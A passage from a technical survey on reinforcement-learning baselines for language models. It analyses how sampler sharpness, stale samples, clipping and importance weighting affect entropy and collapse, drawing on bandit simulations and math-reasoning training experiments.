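Only the second part depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues state their results for a constant added to every advantage, which equals −Δ.

Their sign law gives the sign of the gap for samplers that are ordered relative to the policy. A sampler is sharper than π if the ratio μ(a)/π(a) never decreases as one moves to a more probable token, and flatter if the ratio never increases. Several common settings give a sharper sampler:

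- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.
- Min-p sampling drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.
- A temperature T below 1 raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which favours probable tokens.

Using a temperature above 1 or mixing the policy with a uniform distribution makes the sampler flatter than the policy. Using a temperature above 1 and then truncating makes the sampler neither flatter nor sharper than the policy, and the sign of the gap then depends on the policy.

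According to Theorem 1 of the preprint, the gap is positive for any sharper sampler and negative for any flatter one, unless the policy is uniform or identical to the sampler. So with a sharper sampler, a low baseline sharpens the policy and a high one flattens it. With a flatter sampler, both effects reverse. This fits the earlier result that a low baseline pulls the policy towards the sampler and a high one pushes it away.

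With top-2 sampling, the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes the sampler (0.67, 0.33, 0). The average of u is 0.124 under the sampler and 0.098 under the policy, so the gap is about 0.026. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 at a step size of 1 cuts the entropy by about 0.0026 nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. Other samplers give the following results for the same policy:

| Sampler | μ | Gap δ | Entropy effect of a baseline 0.1 higher |
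|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | 0.026 | +0.0026 |
| Temperature 0.7 | (0.69, 0.26, 0.05) | 0.032 | +0.0032 |
| Temperature 1.2 | (0.56, 0.31, 0.13) | −0.014 | −0.0014 |
| Uniform | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | −0.098 | −0.0098 |

The sign law gives the direction of the baseline's contribution to the entropy change, which can differ from the direction of the total change. Top-2 sampling draws only A, which is correct, and B, which is wrong. The covariance part then lowers the entropy by 0.072, and even a baseline of 1 would offset only 0.009 of this. The baseline matters more at the many positions in a long response where the choice of token hardly affects the reward, because the covariance part there is close to zero while the sampler still differs from the policy.

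A sampler with low entropy also isn't necessarily "sharper". A sampler that always gives C has zero entropy, but its gap is −0.238. Moving the policy towards C at first makes the three probabilities more equal, so a low baseline raises the policy's entropy.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts with truncation, where S is the set of kept tokens. The gap is the total probability of the excluded tokens times the difference between the average of u inside S and its average outside. For top-2 sampling, these averages are 0.124 and −0.140, so the gap is 0.1 × 0.264 ≈ 0.026.

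The remaining step is to show that the average inside S is always larger. This isn't obvious, because u doesn't always rise with probability. It is close to zero for extremely rare tokens, negative for moderately rare ones, and positive only above e^−H. Wang and colleagues compare S with U, the set of tokens whose probability is at least e^−H. Each set consists of the most probable tokens down to some cutoff, so one must contain the other.

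- If S contains U, every excluded token has a negative u. The average of u over the whole policy is at least zero, so the average inside S must be positive.
- If S lies inside U, each excluded token either has a negative u or is a less probable member of U. Within U, u does rise with probability, so no excluded token has a larger u than a kept one. The least probable token always has a negative u, which makes the inequality strict.

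Any sharper sampler is a weighted mixture of such truncations, and its gap is the weighted average of their gaps. In the example, sampling at temperature 0.7 is the same as using the exact policy 53% of the time, top-2 sampling 29% of the time and top-1 sampling 18% of the time. These samplers have gaps of 0, 0.026 and 0.134, so the gap at temperature 0.7 is 0.032. A flatter sampler is a mixture of distributions that keep only the least probable tokens, and the same comparison gives a negative gap for these.

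Wang and colleagues also evaluated the gap on more than 19,000 random and deliberately difficult distributions and found no exception beyond rounding error. The proof is short and complete, so the uncertainty is whether its assumptions fit real training.

Importance sampling doesn't remove the effect under truncation, because no weight can correct for tokens that the sampler never draws. Every kept token has the same ratio π(a)/μ(a), equal to the total probability of the kept tokens under π. In the top-2 example this is 0.9, so token-level ratios reduce the baseline's effect by a tenth and leave its direction unchanged. Exact ratios do cancel the effect when the sampler differs from the policy only in temperature.

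### Why a push accelerates and a pull slows down

The sharpness gap depends on the policy, so an effect that is small at first can grow during training. Wang and colleagues solve exactly a simple case in which k of the n tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely and the rest are equally unlikely. Top-k sampling keeps the k likely tokens, and every draw has the same advantage, −Δ.

Let x be the total probability of the excluded tokens. On average, an update lowers the logit of each kept token by αΔx/k and raises that of each excluded token by αΔx/(n − k). The excluded probability therefore changes at the rate

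dx/dt = α · Δ · κ · x² · (1 − x), with κ = 1/k + 1/(n − k)

With a high baseline, every draw lowers the probability of a kept token, and part of the lost probability goes to excluded tokens. The sampler never draws excluded tokens, so no draw lowers their probability again. As their total probability x grows, the sampler and the policy differ more and the shift gets stronger, until x reaches two thirds. With a low baseline, x shrinks, the sampler and the policy become more alike, and the shift weakens.

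Suppose x starts at 3%. With a high baseline, x takes as long to rise from 3% to 6% as from 6% to 50%. A low baseline with an offset of the same size, acting for the same total time, only reduces x to about 1.5%.

Ordinary learning can stop the push. If the covariance effect widens the logit difference between kept and excluded tokens at a rate ρ, the push keeps growing only when x is above ρ/(αΔκ), and x shrinks below this threshold. A high baseline may therefore be harmless where the model is confident but cause instability where it is uncertain. Top-p sampling also limits the speed of the push, because it excludes at most 1 − p of the probability.

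A baseline equal to the mean reward doesn't prevent this feedback. Some partial responses usually lead to failure, so the next token has a negative average advantage and truncated sampling pushes the policy away from the sampler. Others usually lead to success, so the average advantage is positive and truncated sampling pulls the policy towards the sampler. Wang and colleagues calculate an example with a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens and top-20 sampling, in which x starts at 3% after a partial response that usually fails and 2% after one that usually succeeds. By the time x reaches 50% after the one that usually fails, the entropy there has risen by 4.8 nats. The entropy after the other can fall by at most 0.3 nats, so the total rises even if it fell at first.

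Higher entropy of this kind isn't useful exploration, because the extra probability goes to tokens that the sampler excludes, so they are never rewarded or penalized. The extra probability makes unlikely text more common without necessarily adding correct answers.

### Reconciling the sign law with off-policy collapse

Arnal and colleagues proved that a high baseline usually makes the policy collapse onto one response, but by the sign law, a high baseline raises entropy under truncation. Both can be true because Arnal and colleagues used a fixed sampler, whose relation to the policy changes as the policy learns, while a truncated sampler is always sharper than the current policy.

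Training often makes a policy more peaked than the distribution that produced the old data. If it has raised the probabilities of the most likely responses by the largest factors, the ratio μ(y)/π(y) is lowest for the most probable responses. The old data then act as samples from a flatter distribution, and the sign law implies that a high baseline sharpens the policy. For example, if the policy is the sampler's distribution raised to the power 1.2 and rescaled, the old samples have the same distribution as samples from the current policy at temperature 1.2.

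In an earlier example, the sampler was μ = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the policy was π = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The ratios μ/π are 0.75, 1 and 3, so the sampler is flatter than the policy, and its gap is about −0.10. At a step size of 1, an offset of 0.1 lowers the policy's entropy by about 0.010 nats. The policy becomes more peaked relative to the data, which fits the collapse that Arnal and colleagues proved.

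This explanation is an inference from the two results, and it depends on the ordering condition. Training can also make a policy less peaked than its old data. Suppose the sampler gives three responses probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the policy has learned to give the rare third response more often, with probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The old data are sharper than the policy, so a high baseline at first raises the entropy by making the third response even more probable. Once the policy reaches, say, (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), the data are flatter and the same baseline sharpens the policy. Entropy can therefore rise temporarily before it finally collapses.

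Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that old samples don't always push entropy in the same direction. In almost every step of their simulations with a separate logit for each choice, a high baseline pushed the policy away from the older copy that had generated the samples. They describe the effect on entropy as feedback on entropy's most recent trend rather than a separate cause of change.

### What a first-order result leaves out

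The formula can be badly wrong for large steps. In the opening example, it predicts that reinforcing C at V = 0 with a step size of 1 raises the entropy to 1.14, which is above the maximum for three responses. The actual entropy after the step is 1.08.

It also misses the effect of noise in individual draws, through which the baseline acts in the on-policy theorems of Chung and colleagues. With exact sampling, one full-size step in the example lowers average entropy by 0.086 when the advantage is a constant +1 and by 0.057 when it is a constant −1. For small steps, this effect shrinks with the square of the step size, but it can add up over the many steps of a long run.

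Clipping, which stops an update from moving a token's probability too far from its value under the sampling policy, adds another complication when several updates reuse a batch. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes entropy changes to clipping itself. According to Wang and colleagues, clipping acts on a constant shift like truncation to the unclipped tokens, so the direction of the effect depends on which tokens are unclipped. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that a covariance-type one-step entropy estimate contradicted its observations, which showed a clear interaction between clipping and entropy.

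The sign law also assumes plain gradient steps and a separate set of logits for each partial response, neither of which holds in ordinary language-model training. The Adam optimiser, which scales each parameter's step separately, can reverse the sign at individual positions.

Finally, the formula describes next-token entropy after partial responses that the sampler has already produced, and it holds fixed how often the model reaches each one. An update changes those frequencies too. Entropy can therefore fall at most positions because the model's wording has become more predictable, even though the model still reaches the same variety of solutions. Entropy can also stay high while every response follows the same method.

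## Bandit simulations: watching the policy narrow

The entropy formulas describe one small update, and the limit theorems describe where training ends. Simulations on small bandits show how the policy changes in between. When Chung and colleagues sampled from the current policy, low baselines made the policy narrow too early. When Arnal and colleagues sampled from a fixed distribution, high baselines did so.

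### Three arms and equal variance

The main experiment by Chung and colleagues uses the natural gradient with a step size of 0.025 on three arms with noise-free rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting logits are 0, 3 and 5, so the best arm starts with a probability of 0.6%, the second-best with 12% and the worst with 88%. They ran 15 trajectories for each of four baselines: the minimum-variance baseline b\*, b\* − 1/2, b\* + 1/2, and the mean reward.

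For any given policy, the baselines b\* − 1/2 and b\* + 1/2 give updates with the same average and variance. If runs with these baselines behave differently, neither the average nor the variance can be the reason.

For the natural gradient, b\* is the average of the rewards weighted by 1/π(a), which is 0.98 for the starting policy. The update rule α(r(a) − V)/π(a) then gives the following changes to the drawn arm's logit at the first step:

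| Arm drawn | Starting probability | V = b\* − 1/2 = 0.48 | V = b\* = 0.98 | V = b\* + 1/2 = 1.48 | V = mean reward = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.6% | +2.2 | +0.09 | −2.0 | +3.9 |
| Second-best | 12% | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.16 | +0.13 |
| Worst | 88% | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.003 |

In every column, the best arm's logit gains 0.025 per step on average relative to the worst arm's. An algorithm that followed the average update exactly would favour the second-best arm for a while. That arm's probability would peak at 71% after about 230 steps, and the best arm would overtake it after 400. A noisy run could get stuck on the second-best arm.

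With b\* − 1/2, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some ended at the second-best arm. This baseline is at most 0.5, because b\* is an average of rewards no larger than 1. The second-best arm's reward is therefore always above the baseline, so every draw of that arm makes it more likely to be chosen again. With b\* + 1/2, all 15 runs ended at the best arm and stayed close to the path of the exact gradient, although convergence could be slower.

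The minimum-variance baseline b\* itself gave more scattered paths, and some runs ended at the second-best arm, which has a reward of 0.7. The baseline starts well above 0.7 but falls as the worst arm becomes less likely. When the second-best arm dominates, b\* is below 0.7 if the best arm is more than about 43% as likely as the worst.

All runs with the mean reward reached the best arm, but slowly, because draws of a dominant second-best arm hardly change the policy.

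Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 runs per baseline and found the same pattern. Many runs failed with the lowered baseline and some failed with b\*, while runs with the raised baseline converged reliably. Runs with the mean reward as the baseline also succeeded, but they had twice as many steps. Even 40 successes out of 40 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, and in theory the raised baseline can still reinforce the second-best arm. If that arm dominates and the best arm is more than four times as likely as the worst, b\* + 1/2 is below the second-best arm's reward of 0.7, so drawing that arm makes it more likely to be drawn again.

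The starting policy made a large difference, and fewer runs failed with starting logits of 0, 3 and 3. From a uniform start, b\* and the mean reward both performed very well, but some runs with the lowered baseline still failed. Every run with the raised baseline found the best arm, though rewards varied more than with b\*, possibly because large updates kept moving the policy away from that arm. The differences between baselines also shrank with smaller step sizes, as expected of an effect that comes from noise.

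The ordinary gradient, with a step size of 0.5, showed a milder version of the same pattern. From a uniform start, some runs with the lowered baseline didn't reach the best arm in time, while all runs with the other baselines did. When the best arm started at 2%, a few runs with b\* also failed. These failures may only be delays, since in theory the ordinary gradient eventually converges, at least with two arms and suitably decreasing steps.

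### Two arms with a baseline of −1

Chung and colleagues also simulated the two-arm bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of −1, for which they had proved that a run can stay at the worse arm forever. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that ended at the worse arm rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Larger steps also made the policies settle sooner, whichever arm they settled on.

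With 100 runs per setting, the difference between 5% and 22% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 14% and 22% could be. We also can't conclude from 200 steps that a run would never recover, since a single draw of the better arm could still undo the effect of many bad draws.

To test whether a baseline could help avoid such traps by reducing variance, Chung and colleagues mapped the variance of the ordinary update over all possible three-arm policies. The minimum-variance baseline gave lower variance everywhere than no baseline. They also tried importance sampling without a baseline, drawing arms from an equal mixture of the policy and the uniform distribution. This raised the variance for nearly uniform policies but reduced it much more effectively than the baseline did for nearly deterministic ones, where runs get stuck. They concluded that a good baseline prevents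 the policy from entering those regions.

### Tasks with several steps

To test whether the effect extends beyond bandits, Chung and colleagues used gridworlds, in which an agent moves from square to square until it reaches a goal. The larger one is a 10 × 10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one room, the two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room contains a goal worth 1. Each step discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99, so these goals are worth about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.87 by the shortest route.

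They trained the agent with the natural gradient, calculated the exact value of every action, and shifted each square's minimum-variance baseline up or down. Over 50 runs per setting, the entropy of the agent's actions fell faster with lower baselines, and the average return was sometimes lower too. With a shift of −1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit, so its return was zero. With higher baselines, the entropy stayed higher and returns were generally better, but the policy didn't fully converge to the best route.

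Experiments on a 5 × 5 grid, with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far one worth 1, gave similar results. This time they used the ordinary gradient and constant baselines, with 100 runs per setting. Agents with negative baselines converged faster but sometimes settled for the near goal. Higher baselines made agents more likely to reach the far goal, until the extra variance began to hurt performance.

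One experiment, which used the ordinary gradient in the four-room grid, didn't fit the pattern. Raising or lowering the minimum-variance baseline by the same amount made little difference. Chung and colleagues suspected that the shifts were out of proportion to the advantages, which ranged from about 0.001 to 0.1. When they scaled the shifts to match, higher baselines again gave higher entropy, but this time the extra exploration came with lower returns. They say they don't fully understand why the two kinds of gradient differ.

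### A hundred arms and a fixed sampler

Arnal and colleagues removed the noise altogether. Their bandit has 100 arms with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The sampler is a softmax over logits that rise from 0 to 9.9 in steps of 0.1, regardless of reward. It picks its most common arm 9.5% of the time, one of its ten most common arms 63% of the time, and one of the rarer half less than 1% of the time. The policy starts as a copy of the sampler, with an entropy of about 3.3 nats out of a maximum of 4.6. It then follows the exact average update, without importance ratios, at a learning rate of 1.

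In the reported run, the sampler's mean reward V^μ was about 0.54 and the best arm's reward was 0.999. Raising the baseline towards a value somewhat below V^μ generally improved the policy's reward, but no baseline took it above about 0.89. This ceiling exists because the sampler chooses each arm in the rarer half with a probability below 0.07%, so even with a perfect reward, such an arm has a tiny influence on the policy compared with a common arm with a decent reward.

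At V = 0, the limit policy's probability for each arm is proportional to the arm's sampler probability times its reward. This policy keeps every arm, but its mean reward is only about 0.67 when rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who looked only at the reward after one round would therefore choose a higher baseline.

The number of surviving arms fell as the baseline V rose. Arnal and colleagues report that many arms survived when V was below V^μ, even just below it, but only one survived once V reached V^μ. Entropy dropped almost to zero for the larger baselines. The one remaining arm was the arm with the largest pull, and its reward was lower than that of the best arm that survived at a slightly lower baseline.

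According to the paper's formula for the limit policy, the drop to one arm should come slightly before V^μ. The simulation supports the direction of the effect, but diversity declines steeply before the baseline reaches V^μ, so V^μ is not a safe limit.

### Refreshing the sampler

The second experiment by Arnal and colleagues has 40 rounds of 500 updates each. After every round, the current policy becomes the new sampler.

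Every round improved the policy when the baseline was below the original V^μ. When the baseline was at or above V^μ, the policy ended up always choosing one mediocre arm, and later rounds did not improve it. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, just below V^μ, did not plateau as severely but still produced a worse final policy than baselines of 0.5 or less. This agrees with the theorem that the policy can lose the best arm even when the baseline is below the sampler's mean.

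Like the theorem for repeated rounds, these runs used a fixed V, so they don't cover a baseline that rises with the mean reward. With V fixed at 0.5, the offset Δ is −0.4 when the mean reward reaches 0.9.

The updates contain no sampling noise, so repeating a run with the same rewards would give exactly the same result. The specific numbers, such as the ceiling of 0.89, depend on this one set of random rewards.

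### Why the opposite directions are compatible

| | Chung and colleagues, three arms | Arnal and colleagues, 100 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Source of samples | Current policy | Fixed softmax, refreshed every 500 updates in the repeated rounds |
| Update | One draw at a time | Exact average |
| Gradient | Natural, with some ordinary-gradient runs | Ordinary |
| Baselines that narrow the policy too early | Low: b\* − 1/2, and sometimes b\* | High: V^μ and above, and to a lesser degree just below |
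| Where a narrowed policy can end | An arm that happened to come up early | An arm that the sampler gives often |

Each design excludes the effect the other measures. In the three-arm runs, the baseline cancels from the average update, so all four baselines would have produced the same path if the updates had been exact averages. The 100-arm runs have no unlucky draws for a policy to lock in, and the baseline makes a difference there only because the sampler is not the current policy.

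The contrast is clearest with the mean reward as the baseline. It kept the policy from settling on an arm too early in the three-arm runs, but caused the policy to collapse to a single arm in the 100-arm runs.

The two designs also differ in which arms they sample. On-policy sampling mostly draws the policy's most probable arm, so a low baseline raises that arm's probability and a high baseline lowers it. A fixed sampler keeps drawing arms whose probability under the policy has already become small. With a high baseline, these arms lose still more probability, and most of it goes to the most probable arm.

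*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* says that lowering the baseline makes the policy imitate its sampler, which fits both cases. A policy that imitates a broad, fixed sampler stays broad, but one that samples from itself repeats whatever it has just sampled.

Language-model training often uses a limited number of samples from a slightly outdated sampler, so both effects can occur in the same run. Neither set of simulations shows which one is larger. Noise probably matters less when the sampler is fixed, because an unlucky draw then doesn't affect later draws.

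### What bandits leave out

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* points out that the original justification for the lowered baseline in AsymRE was a bandit analysis. Such an analysis relies on several simplifications, which affect how far it applies to language models.

Unlike a bandit, a language model answers thousands of prompts with shared parameters and sees only a few responses to each. Arnal and colleagues note that learning would be essentially impossible if every prompt were a separate problem. Learning is possible because training on "Please solve 2 + 3 = ?" also helps with "Compute 2 + 3 = ?". Sharing parameters could spread a collapse from one prompt to others, or it could keep the model producing an answer on one prompt because that answer still earns rewards on another.

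A response is also a long sequence of tokens, so averaging exactly over all possible responses is impractical, unlike averaging over 100 arms. The gridworlds are more like text generation because early moves determine which squares the agent sees later, but the natural-gradient runs used exact action values, which nobody can compute for a language model.

All these simulations use plain gradient steps of a fixed size, whereas language-model training normally uses Adam or a similar adaptive optimiser. In the two-arm runs, changing the step size alone raised the failure rate from 5% to 22%, so these failure rates are unlikely to carry over to a model trained with Adam.

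## Language-model experiments with reused samples

The off-policy theorems predict that a policy trained on old samples without importance ratios loses diversity once the baseline reaches the sampler's mean reward. They assume a separate logit for each response, which no language model has, so the prediction has to be tested on language models. Arnal and colleagues ran the most direct test, changing only the baseline between runs. Most other experiments with reused samples either vary the baseline in an algorithm that also reweights failures, or reweight failures without changing the baseline.

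### Sweeping the offset

Arnal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, which has 12,500 high-school mathematics problems, and on a subset of NuminaMath with 142,000 competition-level problems. An older copy of the model generated eight responses to each prompt, and each response received a reward of 1 if correct and −1 if not. The baseline was the mean of the eight rewards plus a fixed offset Δ.

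Each update used 128 responses, and the current model replaced the older copy every 250 updates, so a sample was about 125 updates old on average. The objective had no importance ratios, clipping or KL penalty. The older copy sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, so the sampler differed from the policy mainly in age.

Because the rewards are 1 and −1, an offset of 0.1 here corresponds to 0.05 with rewards of 0 and 1. The table gives the advantages for three kinds of group.

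| Group of eight | Δ = −0.1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six correct, two wrong | correct 0.6, wrong −1.4 | correct 0.5, wrong −1.5 | correct 0.4, wrong −1.6 |
| All correct | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| All wrong | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The offset has little effect in the mixed group but matters more when all eight responses have the same reward. With an ordinary group mean as the baseline, such groups contribute nothing to the policy gradient. A lower baseline raises the probability of all eight responses, even if they are all wrong, and a higher one reduces it, even if they are all correct.

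For Llama 8B on MATH, Arnal and colleagues tried offsets of −0.5, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and averaged three training runs for each. They present the results as curves:

| Offset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to −0.1 | Stable, and generally higher the closer the offset is to 0 | Same tendency, but weaker |
| 0 | Collapses at the very end of the run | Collapses |
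| 0.1 to 0.3 | Collapses, sooner for larger offsets | Collapses |

The vertical axis in the plot of Llama 8B's test accuracy covers only 42% to 50%, so the stable offsets probably differ by a few percentage points at most. Qwen 3B showed the same pattern on MATH, also with three runs per offset. Arnal and colleagues report that the runs on NuminaMath and with Llama 3B support the same conclusions.

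The experiments use entropy to measure diversity. Averaged over three runs of Llama 8B on MATH, entropy fell faster the higher the baseline was, as the theory predicts. Entropy doesn't show whether the model lost different solutions or only different wordings. Test accuracy can't show this either, because the test answers were generated at a temperature of 0.1, where a model rarely gives anything but its most likely response.

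### Does the break fall at zero?

Among the offsets tried, collapse begins at the theorem's transition point. To check this, Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 8B seven more times with an offset of 0 and seven times with −0.1. All seven runs at 0 collapsed, while training at −0.1 was more stable. The collapse at 0 was therefore not due to a single unlucky run, though seven collapses out of seven are still consistent with a true collapse rate as low as about 65%.

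The exact position of the break is less certain. The seven-run comparison included no offset between −0.1 and 0, and at 0 the collapse came late. The runs lasted about 2,000 updates, or eight refreshes of the sampler. If a lower baseline only delays the collapse, a longer run could fail at −0.1 too. All the published runs also refresh the sampler every 250 updates, so they don't test the paper's prediction that older samples require a lower baseline.

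The collapse also differs from the one in the theorem. With an offset of 0, the theorem's final policy is never worse than its sampler, but the language models' training accuracy fell. Arnal and colleagues attribute the fall to lost diversity, which a language model needs to answer a range of problems. The theory of Le Roux and colleagues suggests that the fall could also come from endlessly lowering the probability of old failures, which damages weights that good responses depend on too. Both explanations rely on shared parameters, which the theorem leaves out.

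Arnal and colleagues are cautious about extending their theory from tables to networks. They note that a model's average behaviour over many prompts is more subtle than its behaviour on one, and that the theorems concern the training objective, while developers care about new problems. They hope that similarities between prompts make the theory partly predictive, and they call for larger experiments before drawing definitive conclusions.

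They also compared an offset of −0.1 with GRPO on the same stale data. With the low baseline, both Llama 8B and Qwen 3B learned faster and reached higher test accuracy on MATH, although they don't consider the comparison conclusive. GRPO also uses importance ratios and clipping, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

A separate comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) gave mixed results. The average pass@1 over seven benchmarks was 48.4% with AsymRE and 46.4% with GRPO:

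| Benchmark | GRPO | AsymRE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| MATH-500 | 70.2 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Minerva | 29.0 | 34.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.3 | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.5 | 14.2 |

AsymRE was worse on all three AMC and AIME competition problem sets. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 4.3-point gap on AIME 2025 is little more than one problem. The comparison gives some independent support to the low baseline as a practical method, but it can't show whether collapse begins at zero. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* also reports its own experiments in support of AsymRE.

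### A collapse with a constant baseline

Le Roux and colleagues saw uncorrected REINFORCE collapse under different conditions. They had Llama 3 8B generate 16 responses to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then trained the model for one pass over these roughly 120,000 responses, without generating new ones along the way. The rewards were 1 and −1, with no baseline, which is equivalent to a constant baseline of 0.

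Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply as the model moved away from its data. By the end, most of its responses to the test problems were invalid because they lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer. This supports the explanation that the weights were damaged, since a model that had only narrowed to one way of solving problems could still finish its answers.

The result also seems to conflict with the advice to use a low baseline. About a third of the responses were failures, so the mean reward was about 0.33 and the offset averaged −0.33, well below the −0.1 that kept Llama 8B more stable in the other experiments. But the constant baseline was still above the mean reward for hard prompts, by 0.6 if the model solves the prompt 20% of the time, and these prompts may have caused the collapse.

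It's also possible that a moderately low baseline is not enough, as the theory of Le Roux and colleagues implies. Le Roux and colleagues also used a different optimiser and a nominal learning rate about eight times that of Arnal and colleagues. Running the same setup with a baseline 0.33 below each prompt's own mean reward would help to separate these explanations.

Importance weighting prevented the collapse. TOPR, which shrinks the update against a failed response as the policy becomes less likely to produce it, kept improving on the same data and greatly reduced the share of invalid responses. On MATH, with 32 responses to each of 7,500 training problems, it nearly doubled the base model's pass@1. On GSM8K, PPO soon stopped improving because most samples fell outside its clipping range. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, did better than PPO but stayed well below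 TOPR.

Ordinary importance sampling, which doesn't cap the ratios, produced steadily larger gradients. It initially seemed to work just as well because a limit on the size of each gradient and the small number of failures hid the problem. When Le Roux and colleagues raised this limit from 1 to 100 and used data with 60% failures, the model trained with importance sampling produced invalid reasoning 31% of the time, up from 12% before training. TOPR also did worse under these conditions but still improved on the base model.

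### High baselines with tapered failures

Le Roux and colleagues also trained only on correct responses, which is equivalent to a baseline of −1. Training was stable, but accuracy on GSM8K was substantially lower than when incorrect responses were included. Including them also seems to have widened the range of problems the model could solve, since it left fewer test problems with no correct samples, or with only one to four. Fewer problems without a correct sample mean a higher pass@k, so the higher baseline came with broader coverage here.

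They then varied the baseline c within TOPR. They built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 responses each, one with 10% correct responses and one with 50%, and chose values of c that made the effective share of correct responses range from 1% to 100%. In both datasets, accuracy was highest at an effective share of about 10–20%. The formula for the effective share gives the corresponding baselines:

| Correct responses in the data | Mean reward | Baseline for a 10% share | Baseline for a 20% share | Offset from the mean |
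|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.42 to 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The best baselines are therefore far above the mean reward. Using the mean as the baseline always gives an effective share of 50%. A lower baseline raises the share above 50%, where accuracy fell markedly. Accuracy also fell when the share was too small. In a similar sweep on MATH, the best share was in the same range.

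This tests the baseline directly, but only for updates that taper the failures. In the plain update of Arnal and colleagues, an offset of only 0.1 with the same reward scale led to collapse. They measure the offset from each prompt's mean, while the table measures it from the mean of a whole dataset, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the contrast supports the view that training on stale data requires a low baseline only when the update doesn't taper failures.

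Le Roux and colleagues also repeated the sweep with truncated importance sampling, which tapers successes in the same way as failures. When the effective share of correct responses was low, training lowered the probability of most responses in the dataset, including correct ones. TOPR recovered from this, but truncated importance sampling could not. A high baseline is thus riskier when the method tapers successes as well as failures. At high effective shares, the two methods performed almost equally, and truncated importance sampling reached a slightly higher peak on GSM8K.

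At the same effective share, models scored slightly higher when the share came from selecting responses than when it came from changing the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues applied this in a later experiment with repeated rounds of training. They changed the weight of failures through the data alone, keeping one correct response per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with failures. The model reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% under uniform sampling.

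The experiments' confidence intervals come from resampling the answers of trained models, so they reflect noise in the evaluation, not variation between training runs. The experiments measured accuracy, majority votes and the number of correct answers per problem, but not whether the correct answers used different methods.

### Heavier failures with the same baseline

Stale data can also lower a policy's entropy when the baseline is an ordinary group mean and training uses importance ratios. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO on samples of different ages. Training on fresh samples was stable. With older samples, entropy fell faster and training became less stable, sometimes collapsing suddenly.

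In these experiments, tokens from failed responses outnumbered those from successful ones and contributed more to the loss. One reason is that the model writes longer responses to hard problems, so each failure contains more tokens. Another is that the model fails more often early in training.

Their clipping experiment tested which of these tokens matter. With typical clipping limits, GRPO stops raising a token from a good response once its importance ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops lowering a token from a bad response once the ratio is below 0.8. Xi and colleagues moved one limit at a time:

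- Raising the upper limit admitted more low-probability tokens from good responses. Performance improved, and entropy stopped falling and rose rapidly.
- Lowering the lower limit admitted more low-probability tokens from bad responses. Performance got worse, and entropy collapsed faster.

Both results agree with the first-order entropy formula, in which raising a rare token's probability increases entropy and lowering it reduces entropy. They also fit the argument that failed samples become harmful when training keeps lowering their probability after the policy has stopped producing them. A higher baseline would add weight to every failed token, including common ones, whose suppression raises entropy, and would also reduce the weight on successes. Because the experiment does not vary the baseline, it is evidence for the mechanism behind high-baseline collapse but does not replicate the collapse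 itself.

The full BAPO method adjusts both clipping limits at every update until tokens with positive advantages supply at least 40% of the loss or the limits reach the end of their permitted range. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 70.8% on AIME 2024 and 62.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 69.2% and 59.2% for GRPO. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 87.1% and 80.0%, compared with 84.6% and 78.8%. Each score is an average over 16 answers per problem, which doesn't measure variation between training runs. The 40% target is compatible with the best share of 10–20% in TOPR because BAPO's figure is a share of the loss after clipping, while TOPR's is a share of weighted responses before tapering.

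*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance in asynchronous training, where the model trains while other machines generate responses with slightly older copies of it. A group-mean baseline makes the advantages sum to zero, but successes and failures can still contribute unequally to the loss when their probabilities under the current policy differ. With a softmax, the size of the gradient on a sampled token's own logit is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. With advantages of equal size, the gradient for a token with a probability of 10% in a failed response is 18 times as large as for a token with a probability of 95% in a successful one.

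Response length can have the same effect as raising the baseline. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, used the mean reward of the whole batch as the baseline. If the loss averages over all tokens in the batch, a response with T tokens counts T times, and the average advantage per token is

Cov(R, T) / mean(T)

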